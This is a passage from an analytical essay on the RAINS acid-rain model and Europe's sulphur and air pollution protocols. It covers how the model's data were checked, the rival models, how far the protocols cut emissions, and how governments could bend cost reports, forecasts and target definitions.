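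After the Soviet Union broke up, the convention published the official figures and the modellers' estimates side by side, so anyone could see how far they differed. The figures below come from *Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1998), a progress report by UNECE, the UN commission that runs the convention.

| Sulphur dioxide in 1990 | Government's figure (kt) | RAINS estimate (kt) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
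| Russia (European part) | 4,460 | 5,012 | +12% |
| Ukraine | 2,782 | 3,706 | +33% |
| Belarus | 637 | 843 | +32% |
| Poland | 3,210 | 3,001 | −7% |
| Germany | 5,263 | 5,280 | +0.3% |
| United Kingdom | 3,764 | 3,805 | +1% |

The differences do not prove that anyone cheated. Belarus reported 4 kt of ammonia, compared with 219 kt in RAINS. That gap looks more like a count that left out most farms than an attempt to deceive. The modellers projected cuts from their own estimates and listed the governments' figures in the next column for anyone who wanted to object.

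Secrecy was only part of the problem. In 2002, more than a decade after the Cold War ended, UNECE found that a third of the parties in EMEP's area had never reported any emissions for its newer, finer grid.

### Nine years from first plans to the negotiators' request

American and Canadian scientists raised the idea of an acid rain model at IIASA in 1981, when their governments were looking for independent reviewers for their own dispute. IIASA decided on a three-year European project in 1982 and launched it in March 1983. That spring Eliodoro Runca, the Italian scientist then in charge, visited Moscow, Helsinki, Stockholm, Oslo, Amsterdam and Frankfurt to win support. He and his colleagues promised not to recommend policies or compete with EMEP's centres. By September the UN commission had endorsed the work.

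Hordijk took over in early 1984, with colleagues from Finland, the United States, Austria and Poland. On 26 September he demonstrated the model to the convention's delegates in Geneva during a lunch break. About 25 came, fewer than he had hoped. Some delegations objected that IIASA had no formal link to the UN, and for several months the modellers had to wait in a lounge next to the negotiating room. The Soviet negotiators, who had been sceptical themselves, helped get them in. Hordijk told Rindzevičiūtė that the chief Soviet, Canadian and Dutch negotiators had become convinced they would not reach agreement without the model.

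Arguments over the 30% sulphur cut of 1985, which did not depend on RAINS, made a model more useful. Several large polluters refused to sign, and Soviet experts concluded that identical obligations for every country would not work. In the talks on nitrogen oxides that followed, the Soviet Union insisted on using critical loads as the scientific basis. In 1988, on Soviet initiative, the convention set up a working group to develop strategies on that basis and elected Sokolovsky to chair it.

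A separate task force on integrated assessment modelling acted as an intermediary between the negotiators and the modellers. According to the 1998 progress report, the negotiators' working group said which scenarios it wanted to see, IIASA ran them, and national experts on the task force examined the data and results before the negotiators met again. The results were therefore relevant to the delegates, and people from their own ministries and institutes had already gone through the numbers.

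The modellers had a working version of the model by 1984. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA for the scenarios that led to the second sulphur protocol. Most of the years between 1983 and 1992 seem to have gone into improving the data, mapping critical loads and persuading governments that they needed a model at all.

### How governments checked the data

Hordijk and Amann credit much of this trust to bilateral reviews, in which the modellers went through each country's data with its own experts. Rindzevičiūtė describes what happened when figures looked wrong, for example when a country reported less pollution than the size of its industry suggested. The modellers worked out a more plausible figure and confronted national officials with it, including those of Poland, Italy and Romania, among others. The cause was usually a flawed method rather than a false number. But her source admitted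 that when a method seemed to have been adjusted to give lower emissions, the modellers sometimes thought it polite not to investigate too closely.

Governments could correct the modellers too. By 1998 IIASA had changed its energy forecasts for the Czech Republic, Norway, Poland and Slovakia after comments from national experts. It replaced a RAINS estimate when the national figure was well documented. Italy also submitted an energy scenario, but IIASA could not use it because it was inconsistent. Where a country outside the European Community had no forecast, IIASA produced one with a simple projection model.

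The convention relied on national focal centres, institutes that each calculated critical loads for their own country. A coordinating centre at the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, combined their results into European maps. A government that had mapped its own lakes would find it hard to dismiss the damage as a foreign invention. The arrangement assumes that a country has the scientists to do the work, and Tuinstra argues in *European air pollution assessments* that each country needs its own scientific base to follow the analyses at all.

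The modellers also tried to make RAINS easy to examine. They gave its technical specification free to anyone who asked, added complexity only after consulting likely users, and invited soil scientists, meteorologists, energy experts and officials to criticise it at workshops. Polish scientists helped study its uncertainties. By the late 1990s IIASA had delivered about 900 copies to users in more than 50 countries, so a ministry could enter its own assumptions and see whether the results changed.

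*Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (di Primio, 1996) explains why EMEP could not verify the emissions that countries reported. If a country reported too little sulphur, stations downwind should measure more than the model predicted. But a mismatch could also come from errors in the model or the measurements, so it could not show on its own that a government had lied. Di Primio concluded that, to be certain, inspectors would have to measure every source continuously. EMEP's centres were also national laboratories, and the convention had no independent means of surveillance. The parties nevertheless accepted the tables of who polluted whom as a basis for discussing cuts, because the figures were plausible and open to challenge.

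### Two rival models

While preparing the 1994 protocol, the task force used two models alongside RAINS: the Abatement Strategies Assessment Model (ASAM), from Imperial College London, and the Coordinated Abatement Strategy Model (CASM), from the Stockholm Environment Institute's office in York. CASM, like RAINS, searched for the cheapest way to meet environmental targets.

ASAM instead built up a plan one step at a time, at each step choosing the cut that would reduce exceedance across the map the most for the money. In the lake district from the earlier example, removing sulphur costs 500 euros a tonne in B. In A, it costs 500 euros a tonne for the first 35 kt and 2,000 euros a tonne after that. Spending 1,000 euros on A's cheap controls keeps 0.6 tonnes of sulphur out of the lakes, compared with 0.2 tonnes if the money is spent in B and 0.15 tonnes if it is spent on A's expensive controls.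 ASAM would therefore cut the cheap 35 kt in A first and then 15 kt in B, which is the same plan that an optimisation gives.

With hundreds of map squares, the two methods could give different results. In RAINS, one difficult square could force a country into expensive cuts, but ASAM added up the benefits over the whole map, so large gains elsewhere could outweigh that square. If both models assigned a country a deep cut, its government could be fairly sure that the result did not come from a single difficult square or a mistake in IIASA's program.

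The three models shared so many inputs that agreement between them could not show the inputs were right. All three used EMEP's transfer matrices. ASAM also took its critical load maps from RIVM and its costs from IIASA, so any error in IIASA's price for a scrubber would have carried over into ASAM. The two rivals to RAINS were both built in England. They may have reassured British officials, whose government had refused to sign the 1985 protocol, but they gave Eastern governments no model of their own to compare with RAINS. The closest the East had was the Moscow centre's model of how pollution travels.

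Other checks were more independent. In 1997 Denmark, Finland, Spain and Sweden began a joint project to compare national cost curves and recalculate the damage at different map scales. IIASA could also test its simplified ozone equation against the full atmospheric model in Norway. Gonzalez reports that the equation came within 1 or 2% of the full model's results.

### Explanations for the trust

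Hordijk and Amann believe that governments accepted the RAINS model because researchers from many countries had built it at an institute funded by both East and West. A model built only by Russians or only by Swedes would have aroused suspicion. They also credit the data reviews, the training workshops and the free access to inputs. Both men led the project, one after the other, so they have reason to view it favorably. Some of what they describe also came later, since nobody could look up the inputs online in 1984. But the archives support their main point about the mixed team and the neutral host.

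Rindzevičiūtė puts more weight on persuasion. In her account, Runca and Hordijk had to win partners over one at a time, because IIASA's neutrality was not enough to bring them in. At a 1984 conference in Munich, Hordijk briefed delegates from more than a dozen countries outside the main programme. She also argues that Soviet scientists used the diplomatic opening to pursue work they cared about, and that this changed how their government thought about the environment. She disputes the view of Robert Darst, another scholar of the period, that the Soviet government only pretended to cooperate for the sake of its foreign policy.

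Soviet diplomats may well have had other motives. Lars Björkbom, who chaired the convention's strategy group from 1991 to 1999, suspected that Moscow began to favour sulphur cuts in 1984 mainly to divide NATO during the dispute over American missiles in Europe. If he was right, the Soviet Union helped bring the modellers into the negotiations when it had political reasons to look cooperative. The data reviews and the task force could then build confidence that was missing at the start.

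Political scientists who study the border between science and policy stress that such confidence has to be maintained. Tuinstra and colleagues found that scientists and officials had to keep renegotiating who did what, because each new audience had to be convinced. Hordijk is one of those colleagues, so this view is not entirely independent. The European Union later used RAINS for its own air pollution strategy. *Preparing for the European Thematic Strategy on air pollution* (Tuinstra, 2007) again found that bilateral consultations, a review of the models and good documentation had raised the models' standing with member states. Some industry groups were less happy, because the organisers treated them as interested parties when they wanted to be heard as experts.

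*European Politics with a Scientific Face* (VanDeveer, 1998) gives the most sceptical account. It examines the countries on Europe's periphery, many of them formerly communist. These countries contributed less research than the leading states, had weaker institutions for turning assessments into policy, and faced more pressing political and economic problems. Their officials read the assessments largely as a sign of where the big countries were heading, and concluded that they should pay attention. Countries that came late to the issue, such as Spain, could also feel that others had already set the terms.

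Attendance at the task force is consistent with this. Experts from fifteen countries came to its London meeting at the end of 1998 to review the scenarios for the next protocol. The Czech Republic and Slovakia were the only former Eastern bloc states to send experts. Russia, Ukraine and Poland sent no one. The Netherlands, Switzerland and the Nordic Council of Ministers had paid for IIASA's calculations, and the Nordic countries had been pressing for deep cuts since the 1970s.

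## What did the LRTAP protocols take from the model, and did they cut emissions?

European governments agreed to limit sulphur emissions in 1985, 1994 and 1999. The RAINS model had no part in the 1985 agreement, but it strongly influenced how the later two divided the cuts between countries. There is much less evidence that the model made the total cuts deeper, and most of the fall in emissions probably had other causes.

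### A flat 30% at Helsinki

The Helsinki protocol of 1985 required every party to cut sulphur by at least 30% from its 1980 level by 1993. A country could apply the cut either to its total emissions or to the amount that crossed its borders, so a large country could, in principle, comply by cutting emissions only from the factories nearest its neighbours. The rule took no account of how much acid each lake or forest could absorb.

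Many countries had little left to do to meet the first sulphur protocol's target. *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities* (Forster, 2010), a student paper on both sulphur protocols, counts 21 signatories and reports that ten countries had already met the target by 1985, and 13 by 1987, when the protocol took effect.

### Oslo and the 7% scenario

Negotiators first planned another flat cut, of 60%, for the next sulphur agreement. According to Hordijk and Amann, the negotiators dropped this plan after RAINS calculations showed that targeted cuts would protect nature better and save several billion euros a year. Under the scenario they chose instead, 7% of Europe's ecosystems would receive more sulphur than their critical load, compared with 30% in 1990.

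That scenario also used a figure of 60%, but as a gap closure target, meaning that each map square had to lose 60% of its excess deposition, measured from 1980. The emission cuts needed to achieve this varied widely between countries. In the protocol that governments signed at Oslo in 1994, Germany promised to emit 83% less in 2000 than in 1980 and Spain 35% less, while Greece did not have to cut at all. Britain promised cuts of 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010. Forster gives the average cut as 50.8%, which is less than the flat cut would have required.

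Hordijk and Amann say that the protocol differed only slightly from the scenario. They also say that 33 European governments agreed to it, but the United Nations' official record of the *Protocol on Further Reduction of Sulphur Emissions* lists 28 signatories, which are 27 states (including Canada) and what is now the European Union. Russia, Ukraine and Poland signed but have never ratified the protocol, so it does not bind them.

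### Gothenburg: four pollutants and weaker ceilings

The Gothenburg protocol of 1999 set national ceilings for 2010 on emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and ammonia. *Integrated Assessment Modelling for the Protocol to Abate Acidification* (Amann, Bertok and colleagues, November 1999) reports that about a thousand scientists and policymakers spent four years preparing it. In January 1999 the negotiators chose the RAINS scenario G5/2 to guide the final talks. It was a middle option, stricter than existing policy but well short of what technology allowed.

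The ceilings they agreed on were much weaker. The table below uses IIASA's figures for Europe and the revised G5/2 scenario. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the share of the scenario's cuts beyond the baseline that governments accepted.

| Cut in Europe's emissions, 1990–2010 | Baseline | Agreed ceilings | Model scenario | Share of extra cuts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
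| Sulphur dioxide | 62% | 63% | 73% | 11% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 38% | 40% | 45% | 35% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 37% | 40% | 45% | 32% |
| Ammonia | 12% | 17% | 24% | 39% |

For sulphur, the pollutant that had been in RAINS the longest, the protocol added only 445 kilotonnes (kt) to the cuts expected from existing policies, or about 1% of Europe's 1990 emissions. The additional cut varied widely between countries.

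| Sulphur dioxide (kt) | 1990 | Baseline for 2010 | Model scenario | Agreed ceiling | Share of extra cut accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 201 | 73 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Czech Republic | 1,873 | 366 | 283 | 283 | 100% |
| Denmark | 182 | 90 | 60 | 55 | 117% |
| United Kingdom | 3,805 | 980 | 499 | 625 | 74% |
| Germany | 5,280 | 581 | 463 | 550 | 26% |
| Italy | 1,679 | 567 | 290 | 500 | 24% |
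| France | 1,250 | 448 | 219 | 400 | 21% |
| Poland | 3,001 | 1,397 | 722 | 1,397 | 0% |
| Romania | 1,331 | 594 | 148 | 918 | none (ceiling above baseline) |

The fifteen countries then in the European Union accepted 48% of the extra sulphur cuts that the scenario assigned to them. In the rest of Europe, the sulphur ceilings added up to 198 kt more than the baseline, mostly because of Romania. Some ceilings for other pollutants allowed emissions to grow. Portugal, for example, could emit 25% more nitrogen oxides in 2010 than in 1990. Amann and colleagues attributed these departures from the scenario to domestic considerations.

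Many of the numbers nevertheless seem to come straight from the model. Across all four pollutants, 22 agreed ceilings were below the baseline and matched the scenario to the kilotonne, including Germany's 1,081 kt for nitrogen oxides and Poland's 468 kt for ammonia. However, the scenario figures come from a revised version of G5/2, and the modellers may have taken some of the matching numbers from what governments had already offered.

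In 1990 acid deposition exceeded the critical load on 93 million hectares of Europe's ecosystems. IIASA expected this area to fall by 2010 to 17 million hectares under the baseline, 15 million under the protocol's weaker ceilings and 8 million under the scenario. The protocol would therefore deliver 23% of the scenario's extra protection for 32% of its extra cost (€2.8 billion a year compared with €8.5 billion). A smaller effort should give better value, because countries can start with the cheapest controls, so this result suggests that governments made some of their cuts in the wrong places. That conclusion is tentative, because part of the money went on reducing ozone and nitrogen damage, and IIASA warned that some of the cost estimates might be too high.

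The protocol looks better when measured by total excess acid across all ecosystems. The agreed ceilings would cut that total by 96% from its 1990 level, and the scenario would cut it by 98%.

The measurements had also changed since Oslo. IIASA now calculated that 16% of ecosystems had been above their critical load for acidity in 1990, whereas the earlier sulphur calculations had put the figure at 30%. Changes to the maps probably explain much of the difference. By 1999, 24 countries had submitted their own critical loads, and the database covered 1.3 million ecosystems. The 7% promised at Oslo therefore cannot be compared with the 2.6% that IIASA expected after Gothenburg.

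Hordijk and Amann write that 35 countries had signed the *Protocol to Abate Acidification, Eutrophication and Ground-level Ozone* by 1999. The United Nations lists 31 signatories, four of which signed in 2000. Russia and Ukraine are not on the list, so IIASA's European totals include ceilings that those two countries never accepted. Poland signed on the last possible day and has not ratified the protocol.

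Others ratified long after the 2010 deadline for meeting the ceilings: Greece and Ireland in 2023, Austria in 2024 and Italy in December 2025. The delay mattered less because European Union law had meanwhile set national ceilings for member states. Across Europe, sulphur emissions eventually fell further than the protocol required, but nitrogen oxides from traffic fell less than the negotiators had expected.

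### The 2012 revision and the talks now under way

For the next round, IIASA used GAINS to give negotiators five ambition levels, from LOW to HIGH, detailing the measures each country would take. In May 2012 the negotiators agreed on percentage cuts for 2020. IIASA ran these cuts through the model and found that they would improve the air less than fully enforcing laws that governments had already passed. The cuts did not become binding until 7 October 2019, less than three months before the start of 2020, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to the Protocol and Annexes II to IX*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

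Governments decided in 2023 to revise the protocol again. In Geneva in December 2025, they agreed on an initial framework for calculating the new targets, according to *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* by AirClim, an environmental group that follows the talks. The aim is to halve the damage to health and ecosystems across the convention's whole region by 2040, compared with 2015.

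The calculations will assume that the population does not change. This lowers the cuts the model requires, because polluted air kills mostly older people and Europe is ageing. If ageing alone raised deaths from a given level of pollution by 20%, governments would have to cut people's exposure by 58% to halve the deaths, because 1.2 × 0.42 is about 0.5. With a static population, the model requires a cut of only 50%. AirClim expects the resulting commitments for the European Union to go only modestly beyond current law.

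Delegates have also not decided whether halving the damage to nature refers to the most sensitive ecosystems or to moderately sensitive ones. Protecting the most sensitive would require much deeper cuts, especially in ammonia from farms. Some of the bargaining is now about the model's assumptions and definitions, before governments have national targets to negotiate.

Britain also wanted the technical rules for farming to be voluntary guidance, and the United States would not endorse a statement that methane contributes to climate change. The negotiators met again in May 2026, and *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (Council of the European Union, 2026) contains the statements the European Union delivered there. The convention's governing body next meets on 7–10 December 2026 (United Nations, *Executive Body for the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*).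 AirClim does not expect a revised protocol before the end of 2027.

### Would emissions have fallen anyway?

Hordijk and Amann reported in 2007 that Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen by more than 60% in twenty years, and they called the convention one of the most successful environmental treaties. Forster notes that compliance with the two sulphur protocols was almost perfect. But countries can comply perfectly with a treaty that requires only what they were going to do anyway, so the useful comparison is with what emissions would have been without the treaty.

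Some of the fall in emissions came from changes in fuel. According to UNECE, the energy forecasts behind the Gothenburg baseline had coal use in the European Community falling by 30% between 1990 and 2010, and gas use rising by 72%. Gas contains very little sulphur. A government or power company might prefer it because it has its own supply or wants to reduce local coal smoke, without considering the damage sulphur does to lakes in Norway.

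Economic collapse cut emissions in the former Eastern bloc. In IIASA's baseline, sulphur dioxide emissions fall between 1990 and 2010 by 50% in Lithuania, 41% in Belarus and 36% in Estonia, with no spending on sulphur controls. Those countries were burning less fuel, and presumably cleaner fuel. Germany's emissions fall by 89% in the same baseline, with controls costing €3.3 billion a year.

The timing of the cuts also fits. Forster grouped countries and tracked their emissions from 1980 to 2002. In Poland, Slovenia and the Czech Republic, emissions hardly changed until 1989 and then fell steadily for a decade. In Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria, they were already falling slowly and began falling much faster that same year. Most Western European countries had been cutting emissions at a constant rate since 1980, with no noticeable change after either protocol.

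A steady decline is weak evidence against the treaties, though. Each further tonne costs more to remove, so a country that keeps cutting at the same pace through add-on controls is making a growing effort. Governments may also have started cutting during negotiations, in which case there would be no sudden change after they signed.

In *A Tale of Two Collectives* (1997), Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent treated the emission cuts of the 1980s as voluntary, with each country seeking cleaner air for itself, and took account of where its pollution landed. Their model explained the cuts in sulphur better than those in nitrogen oxides, which is roughly what one would expect if countries cut sulphur largely out of self-interest. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), Ringquist and Kostadinova studied the Helsinki Protocol using methods that account for countries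 choosing whether to ratify. They found that the countries that ratified had cut their emissions substantially, but they detected no effect from the protocol itself.

In *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, Finus and Tjotta (2003) asked whether the Oslo targets went beyond what countries would have chosen alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that each tonne of sulphur a country removes prevents €600 of damage at home and €900 abroad, and that the last tonne of an x% cut costs €20x. A country that considers only itself will stop at 30%, where the last tonne costs €600. The best cut for all the countries together is 75%, where the last tonne costs €1,500.

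Game theorists call the 30% outcome a Nash equilibrium, because no country can do better by changing only its own choice. The 75% outcome is the social optimum. A treaty that requires 30% changes nothing, even if every member complies. Requiring 75% would achieve a lot, but each member could save money by moving back towards 30% while still benefiting from the others' cuts.

Finus and Tjotta calculated both benchmarks for Oslo and concluded that the protocol was not a major advance. They also found that more ambitious targets would have failed because countries would have been too tempted to free-ride. If they are right, countries could not have agreed on much deeper cuts even with a better model, because the obstacle was their conflicting interests rather than a disagreement about facts.

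This conclusion depends on putting a price on damage, which RAINS deliberately did not do. If governments valued their forests more or less than the calculation assumes, the cuts each would have chosen alone would also be larger or smaller. Some of what looks like self-interest may also have come from the convention's science. By 1994 governments knew what acid was doing to their own soils partly because they had been asked to map it under the convention.

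In the broadest statistical test, *Do collective actions clear common air*, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) used data from 30 European countries between 1960 and 2002 to compare those that had signed and ratified each protocol with those that had not. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other. If emissions fell by 40% in the ratifying countries and by 35% elsewhere, at most 5 percentage points of the fall could be attributed to the protocol. They also controlled for shocks that hit all countries in the same year and gave each country its own curved trend. They found no significant effect from either the Helsinki or the Oslo protocol.

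This is stronger evidence than Forster's graphs, but it has weaknesses. If a treaty works slowly, by gradually changing investment in power stations over a decade, its effect could look much like a country's own trend, and the method would remove both. The data cover only the first four years after Oslo took effect in 1998 and stop before the deadlines of 2005 and 2010. The comparison also assumes that the protocols did not influence countries outside them. If pressure from the convention led a country that had refused to sign to cut its emissions too, the gap between the groups would shrink and the treaty would seem less effective than it was.

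### How a weak promise could still move a laggard

Marc Levy's *European Acid Rain* (1993) argues that this pressure was real. He called the process tote-board diplomacy, after the boards on which charity fund-raisers display who has pledged how much. In his account, the protocols worked more as a public register of commitments than as rules. Governments that had already decided to cut emissions signed at once, which made the others look bad. Governments that lagged had to explain themselves at every meeting, while their neighbours and their own environmental groups could point to the list.

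The theory explains why a flat 30% cut that many countries had already met might still have been useful, but it is hard to test because the effect would appear largely among countries that had not signed. Britain, for example, refused to sign at Helsinki but met the 30% target anyway, although its forecasts before 1989 had predicted a smaller fall. Forster attributes this at least partly to an industrial recession. The pressure Levy describes should also have been weakest on countries that sent little pollution abroad, and the combined emissions of Ireland, Greece and Portugal never fell much below 90% of their 1980 level before 2002. But those were also the poorer countries of Western Europe, so their economic growth could explain the same pattern.

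The sulphur ceilings agreed at Gothenburg were barely lower than the baseline, but the baseline already included earlier promises. UNECE explains that, for members of the European Community, the baseline used a government's own reduction plan whenever that was stricter than existing law. Britain's baseline was therefore 980 kt, the figure it had promised at Oslo for 2010, although its laws at the time would have cut emissions only to 1,099 kt. Across Europe, such plans lowered the baseline by just 1%. However, governments may have passed some of the existing laws to meet their Oslo promises, and the tables don't show how much those laws lowered the baseline.

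### What the model could have caused

These studies test whether joining a protocol changed emissions, not whether RAINS did, and only the work on Oslo concerns an agreement that used the model. They still narrow down what effect RAINS could have had.

RAINS most clearly affected how the cuts were distributed. Without it, the negotiators would probably have agreed on a cut close to their flat 60%, which would have cost more and protected less. Economic collapse and the switch to gas cannot explain why they replaced the flat rate with a different figure for each country, or why so many Gothenburg ceilings match the scenario exactly. The benefit was smaller than the model projected because countries often emitted less than their ceilings allowed for unrelated reasons, and in those cases the ceilings did not determine where cuts took place.

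The evidence that RAINS made the total cut larger is weak. Aakvik and Tjøtta found no significant effect on emissions from either the Oslo protocol, which used the model, or the Helsinki protocol, which used none. At Gothenburg, governments knew what the scenario was projected to achieve and cost, and they accepted about a tenth of the extra sulphur cuts in it.

The model may also have made governments more willing to sign. Forster argues that differentiated targets probably made the Oslo protocol possible, even though they did little to change emissions. Britain and Spain signed at Oslo after staying out of Helsinki. For some countries the attraction was simply that the model-based targets required so little of them, and Greece could sign without planning any cut. Britain is a better example of the model making a government more willing to sign, because it accepted an 80% cut, though its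 power stations were moving from coal to gas over the same period.

Neither Cold War superpower ever became legally bound by a limit that came out of the model. Moscow signed the flat cut at Helsinki, which needed no model. Russia then signed Oslo without ratifying it and stayed out of Gothenburg. The United States did not sign Oslo and accepted Gothenburg on separate terms, since RAINS calculated ceilings only for Europe. The countries that were bound by limits from the model were mostly Western European neighbours and Central European states preparing to join the European Union.

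## Where was the acid rain modelling gamed, bent or ignored?

Governments supplied many of the numbers in RAINS, chose its targets and decided whether to accept its results. Each step gave them a chance to lighten their own obligations, but outright falsification is hard to find in the record. Most of the failures came from wrong forecasts or open bargaining. One of the largest occurred because diesel vehicles polluted more on the road than in official tests.

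### Costs and forecasts

A government that exaggerates its costs can shift cuts to its neighbours. In the lake district example, a tonne cut in country A helps the lakes three times as much as a tonne cut in B, so the cheapest plan had A cut 40 kilotonnes (kt) of sulphur at 500 euros a tonne. Suppose A instead reports a cost of 2,000 euros a tonne. Keeping a tonne out of the lakes then appears to cost 2,000 / 0.3 ≈ 6,700 euros in A and 500 / 0.1 = 5,000 euros in B. The optimiser's cheapest plan is now for B to cut all 100 kt of its emissions, which lowers deposition by 10 kt, and for A to cut 6.7 kt, which lowers it by the remaining 2 kt. The true total cost rises from 20 million euros to about 53 million, while A's share falls to 3.3 million.

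An inflated forecast has a similar effect. In the version where only A's first 35 kt are cheap to remove, A might forecast emissions of 120 kt when it expects 100. The optimiser would still assign A the cheap 35 kt but subtract them from 120, so A's ceiling would be 85 kt instead of 65, and B would have to make up the difference.

| | A really cuts | B cuts | A really pays | B pays | True total |
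|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat costs, honest report | 40 kt | 0 | €20m | €0 | €20m |
| Flat costs, A reports €2,000 a tonne | 6.7 kt | 100 kt | €3.3m | €50m | €53.3m |
| Rising costs, honest forecast | 35 kt | 15 kt | €17.5m | €7.5m | €25m |
| Rising costs, A forecasts 120 kt | 15 kt | 75 kt | €7.5m | €37.5m | €45m |

The false cost report works only if A claims more than 1,500 euros a tonne, three times B's cost. A lie that big would be conspicuous, and B would have 50 million euros at stake, so it would have good reason to investigate. Real governments also had less room to lie about costs, because RAINS assumed the same equipment prices everywhere, but they did supply facts about their own fuel and power stations. *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe* (Suutari, Amann and colleagues, 2001) describes an earlier test of the model, which found the results sensitive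 to how heavily boilers were used and how much sulphur the fuel contained. Changing these inputs could alter the cuts for individual countries while leaving the overall European pattern much the same. A modest misstatement could therefore have helped one country without making the whole plan look odd.

The clearest documented case of a biased input comes from the Netherlands. *The Gothenburg Protocol* (2008), a review later published in a journal (Kelly, Lumbreras and colleagues, 2010), compared the forecasts behind the 1999 ceilings with what had happened since in six countries. The Netherlands had several economic scenarios and chose one with growth of 3.8% a year for the negotiations. The review calls this approach "strategic". The Dutch wanted obligations they could meet without giving up their economic targets. Growth averaged 2.5% a year between 1990 and 2005, and by 2008 the country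 expected to meet three of its four ceilings, partly thanks to that scenario. This was not quite lying, since nobody could have proved the forecast false in 1999. But if growth was slower than forecast, the Dutch would have an easier ceiling and their neighbours would have more pollution than necessary.

Kelly and colleagues found errors in both directions, whereas widespread padding should have made most forecasts too high. By 2008 Portugal expected to use 38% less energy in 2010 than the protocol's forecast had assumed, and Sweden 6% less. But Spain expected to use 28.5% more and Ireland 11% more, with Ireland's population heading for 23% above the assumed figure. Even the Dutch expected to use 5% more, because they had counted on improvements in energy efficiency that did not fully arrive. A forecast that is too low gives a country a ceiling it will struggle to meet, so these look like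 honest mistakes. Portugal's is harder to classify, because a forecast that far above the outcome could be either padding or a mistake.

### Choosing how much damage counts

A small change in how the negotiators and modellers defined a target could save a country as much as a false cost report. Suppose the lake district's critical load of 20 kt is the modellers' usual fifth percentile, which leaves 5% of ecosystems unprotected, and leaving 10% unprotected would raise it to 26 kt. With the same 60% gap closure, the deposition target rises from 28 kt to 31.6 kt, and A has to cut 28 kt instead of 40 kt, which saves it 6 million euros.

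The modellers removed some difficult map squares from the calculation and let countries miss their targets in others, which also changed who had to pay. Suutari and colleagues defend the second practice by arguing that the critical loads in a single troublesome place might be wrong. That is a reasonable argument, and the task force could examine the choice, but countries upwind or downwind of expensive squares still had an interest in what was decided.

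The definition of gap closure also changed. According to CONCAWE, the European oil industry's research body, in the 2012 revision it meant a share of the improvement that the best available technology could deliver beyond current law, rather than a share of the distance to the critical load. If current law would leave the lakes with 40 kt and technology could reduce that only to 30 kt, closing 60% of the new gap gives a target of 34 kt, compared with 28 kt under the old definition. The new definition never requires more than technology can deliver, but a delegate could report the same percentage for a much weaker target.

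Patt (1999) argues in *Separating Analysis from Politics* that critical loads contained political choices that people did not notice. European policymakers had repeatedly investigated cost-benefit analysis, which compares the price of cutting emissions with the monetary value of the damage prevented, but found the results of little use. Critical loads replaced it because they seemed more reliable and less dependent on values. Patt found that they had many of the same uncertainties and required many of the same political decisions. Policymakers ignored or overlooked this because they wanted to act quickly.

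With RAINS, those decisions moved from pricing a dead lake, as a cost-benefit analysis requires, to setting critical loads and targets. Someone must decide how much chemical change in the soil counts as damage, and then what share of ecosystems to give up. Scientists can describe the consequences of each answer but cannot derive the right one from measurements. Using thresholds also replaced doubt about prices with doubt about thresholds, and Suutari and colleagues list the threshold concept among the model's structural uncertainties.

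A defender of critical loads could accept all this and still argue that governments needed a workable convention, since no measure free of value choices was available. Patt's own evidence that critical loads contributed significantly to policy supports this argument. The choice of the fifth percentile could be arbitrary and still useful, like a common unit of measurement.

The reply is convincing as long as the parties remember that they are using a convention. If they treat the critical load as a fact of nature, a country that loses under the fifth percentile will seem to be disputing the science when it asks for the tenth. A joint model is safer if it shows results for several percentiles, so delegates can see what they are choosing.

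### Even odds of missing the target

During the Gothenburg talks, industry and some governments complained about uncertainty in RAINS. Earlier studies had tested only separate parts of the model. Suutari and colleagues at IIASA, funded by the British government, made the first attempt to trace errors through the whole chain from fuel to ecosystems. They published it in May 2001, a year and a half after governments signed the protocol.

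They gave each uncertain input a coefficient of variation (CV), which is its standard deviation divided by its average. Many of these figures were expert judgements. When a calculation multiplies two independent inputs, their uncertainties combine roughly as

CV(emissions)² ≈ CV(fuel use)² + CV(emissions per unit of fuel)²

For British coal-fired power stations in 1990, the analysis assumed standard deviations of 6% for fuel use and 5% for sulphur per unit of fuel, which combine to 7.8%. The stations' estimated emissions were 2,550 kt, so the standard deviation was 199 kt and the 95% confidence interval was about ±16%. For Britain as a whole the interval was only ±11%, because an overestimate in one sector could offset an underestimate in another. It widened to ±15% for 2010, mainly because future fuel use was less certain. The analysis assumed larger errors for Eastern European countries,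 whose statistics were less reliable.

Next, the team estimated the uncertainty in deposition. They could not examine errors inside EMEP's atmospheric model, so they used weather variation between 1985 and 1995 as a stand-in. For critical loads, they took coefficients of variation of 22% for sulphur and 12% for nitrogen from a study of German forest soils and applied them to the whole continent. They then combined the uncertain deposition with the uncertain critical loads to calculate the probability that a given share of each square's ecosystems would be safe.

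| Ecosystems unprotected in 2010 | 5% chance of less than | Median | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.9% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| European Union (15 members) | 1.8% | 4.1% | 12.4% |
| Netherlands | 30.7% | 59.1% | 79.4% |
| Germany | 4.8% | 13.5% | 37.3% |
| Czech Republic | 2.2% | 13.9% | 55.3% |
| France | 0.2% | 0.7% | 16.2% |
| Spain | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Negotiators had worked from the median alone, so on these figures they had even odds of missing whatever level of protection they expected. Suutari and colleagues concluded that governments should decide both where to set a target and how certain they want to be of reaching it. They left open how much more it would cost to be more certain.

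Some of the uncertainty came from governments' own reporting. France and Russia had supplied only a few critical loads for each grid square. Where deposition is close to those values, a small error can move many ecosystems from safe to unsafe at once. A country that maps its land poorly therefore makes the model less reliable where its own obligations are at stake.

The modellers argued that they had designed RAINS to limit the effect of such errors, for example by giving less weight to extreme weather. Their tests also suggested that the calculated cuts were probably the minimum needed, so governments were unlikely to regret making them. But Suutari and colleagues warned that their uncertainty estimates were the most uncertain part of the analysis. They had also assumed that most errors in different sectors were independent and so tended to cancel out, an assumption that soon proved wrong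 for diesel vehicles.

### Spain and the countries that wanted a different answer

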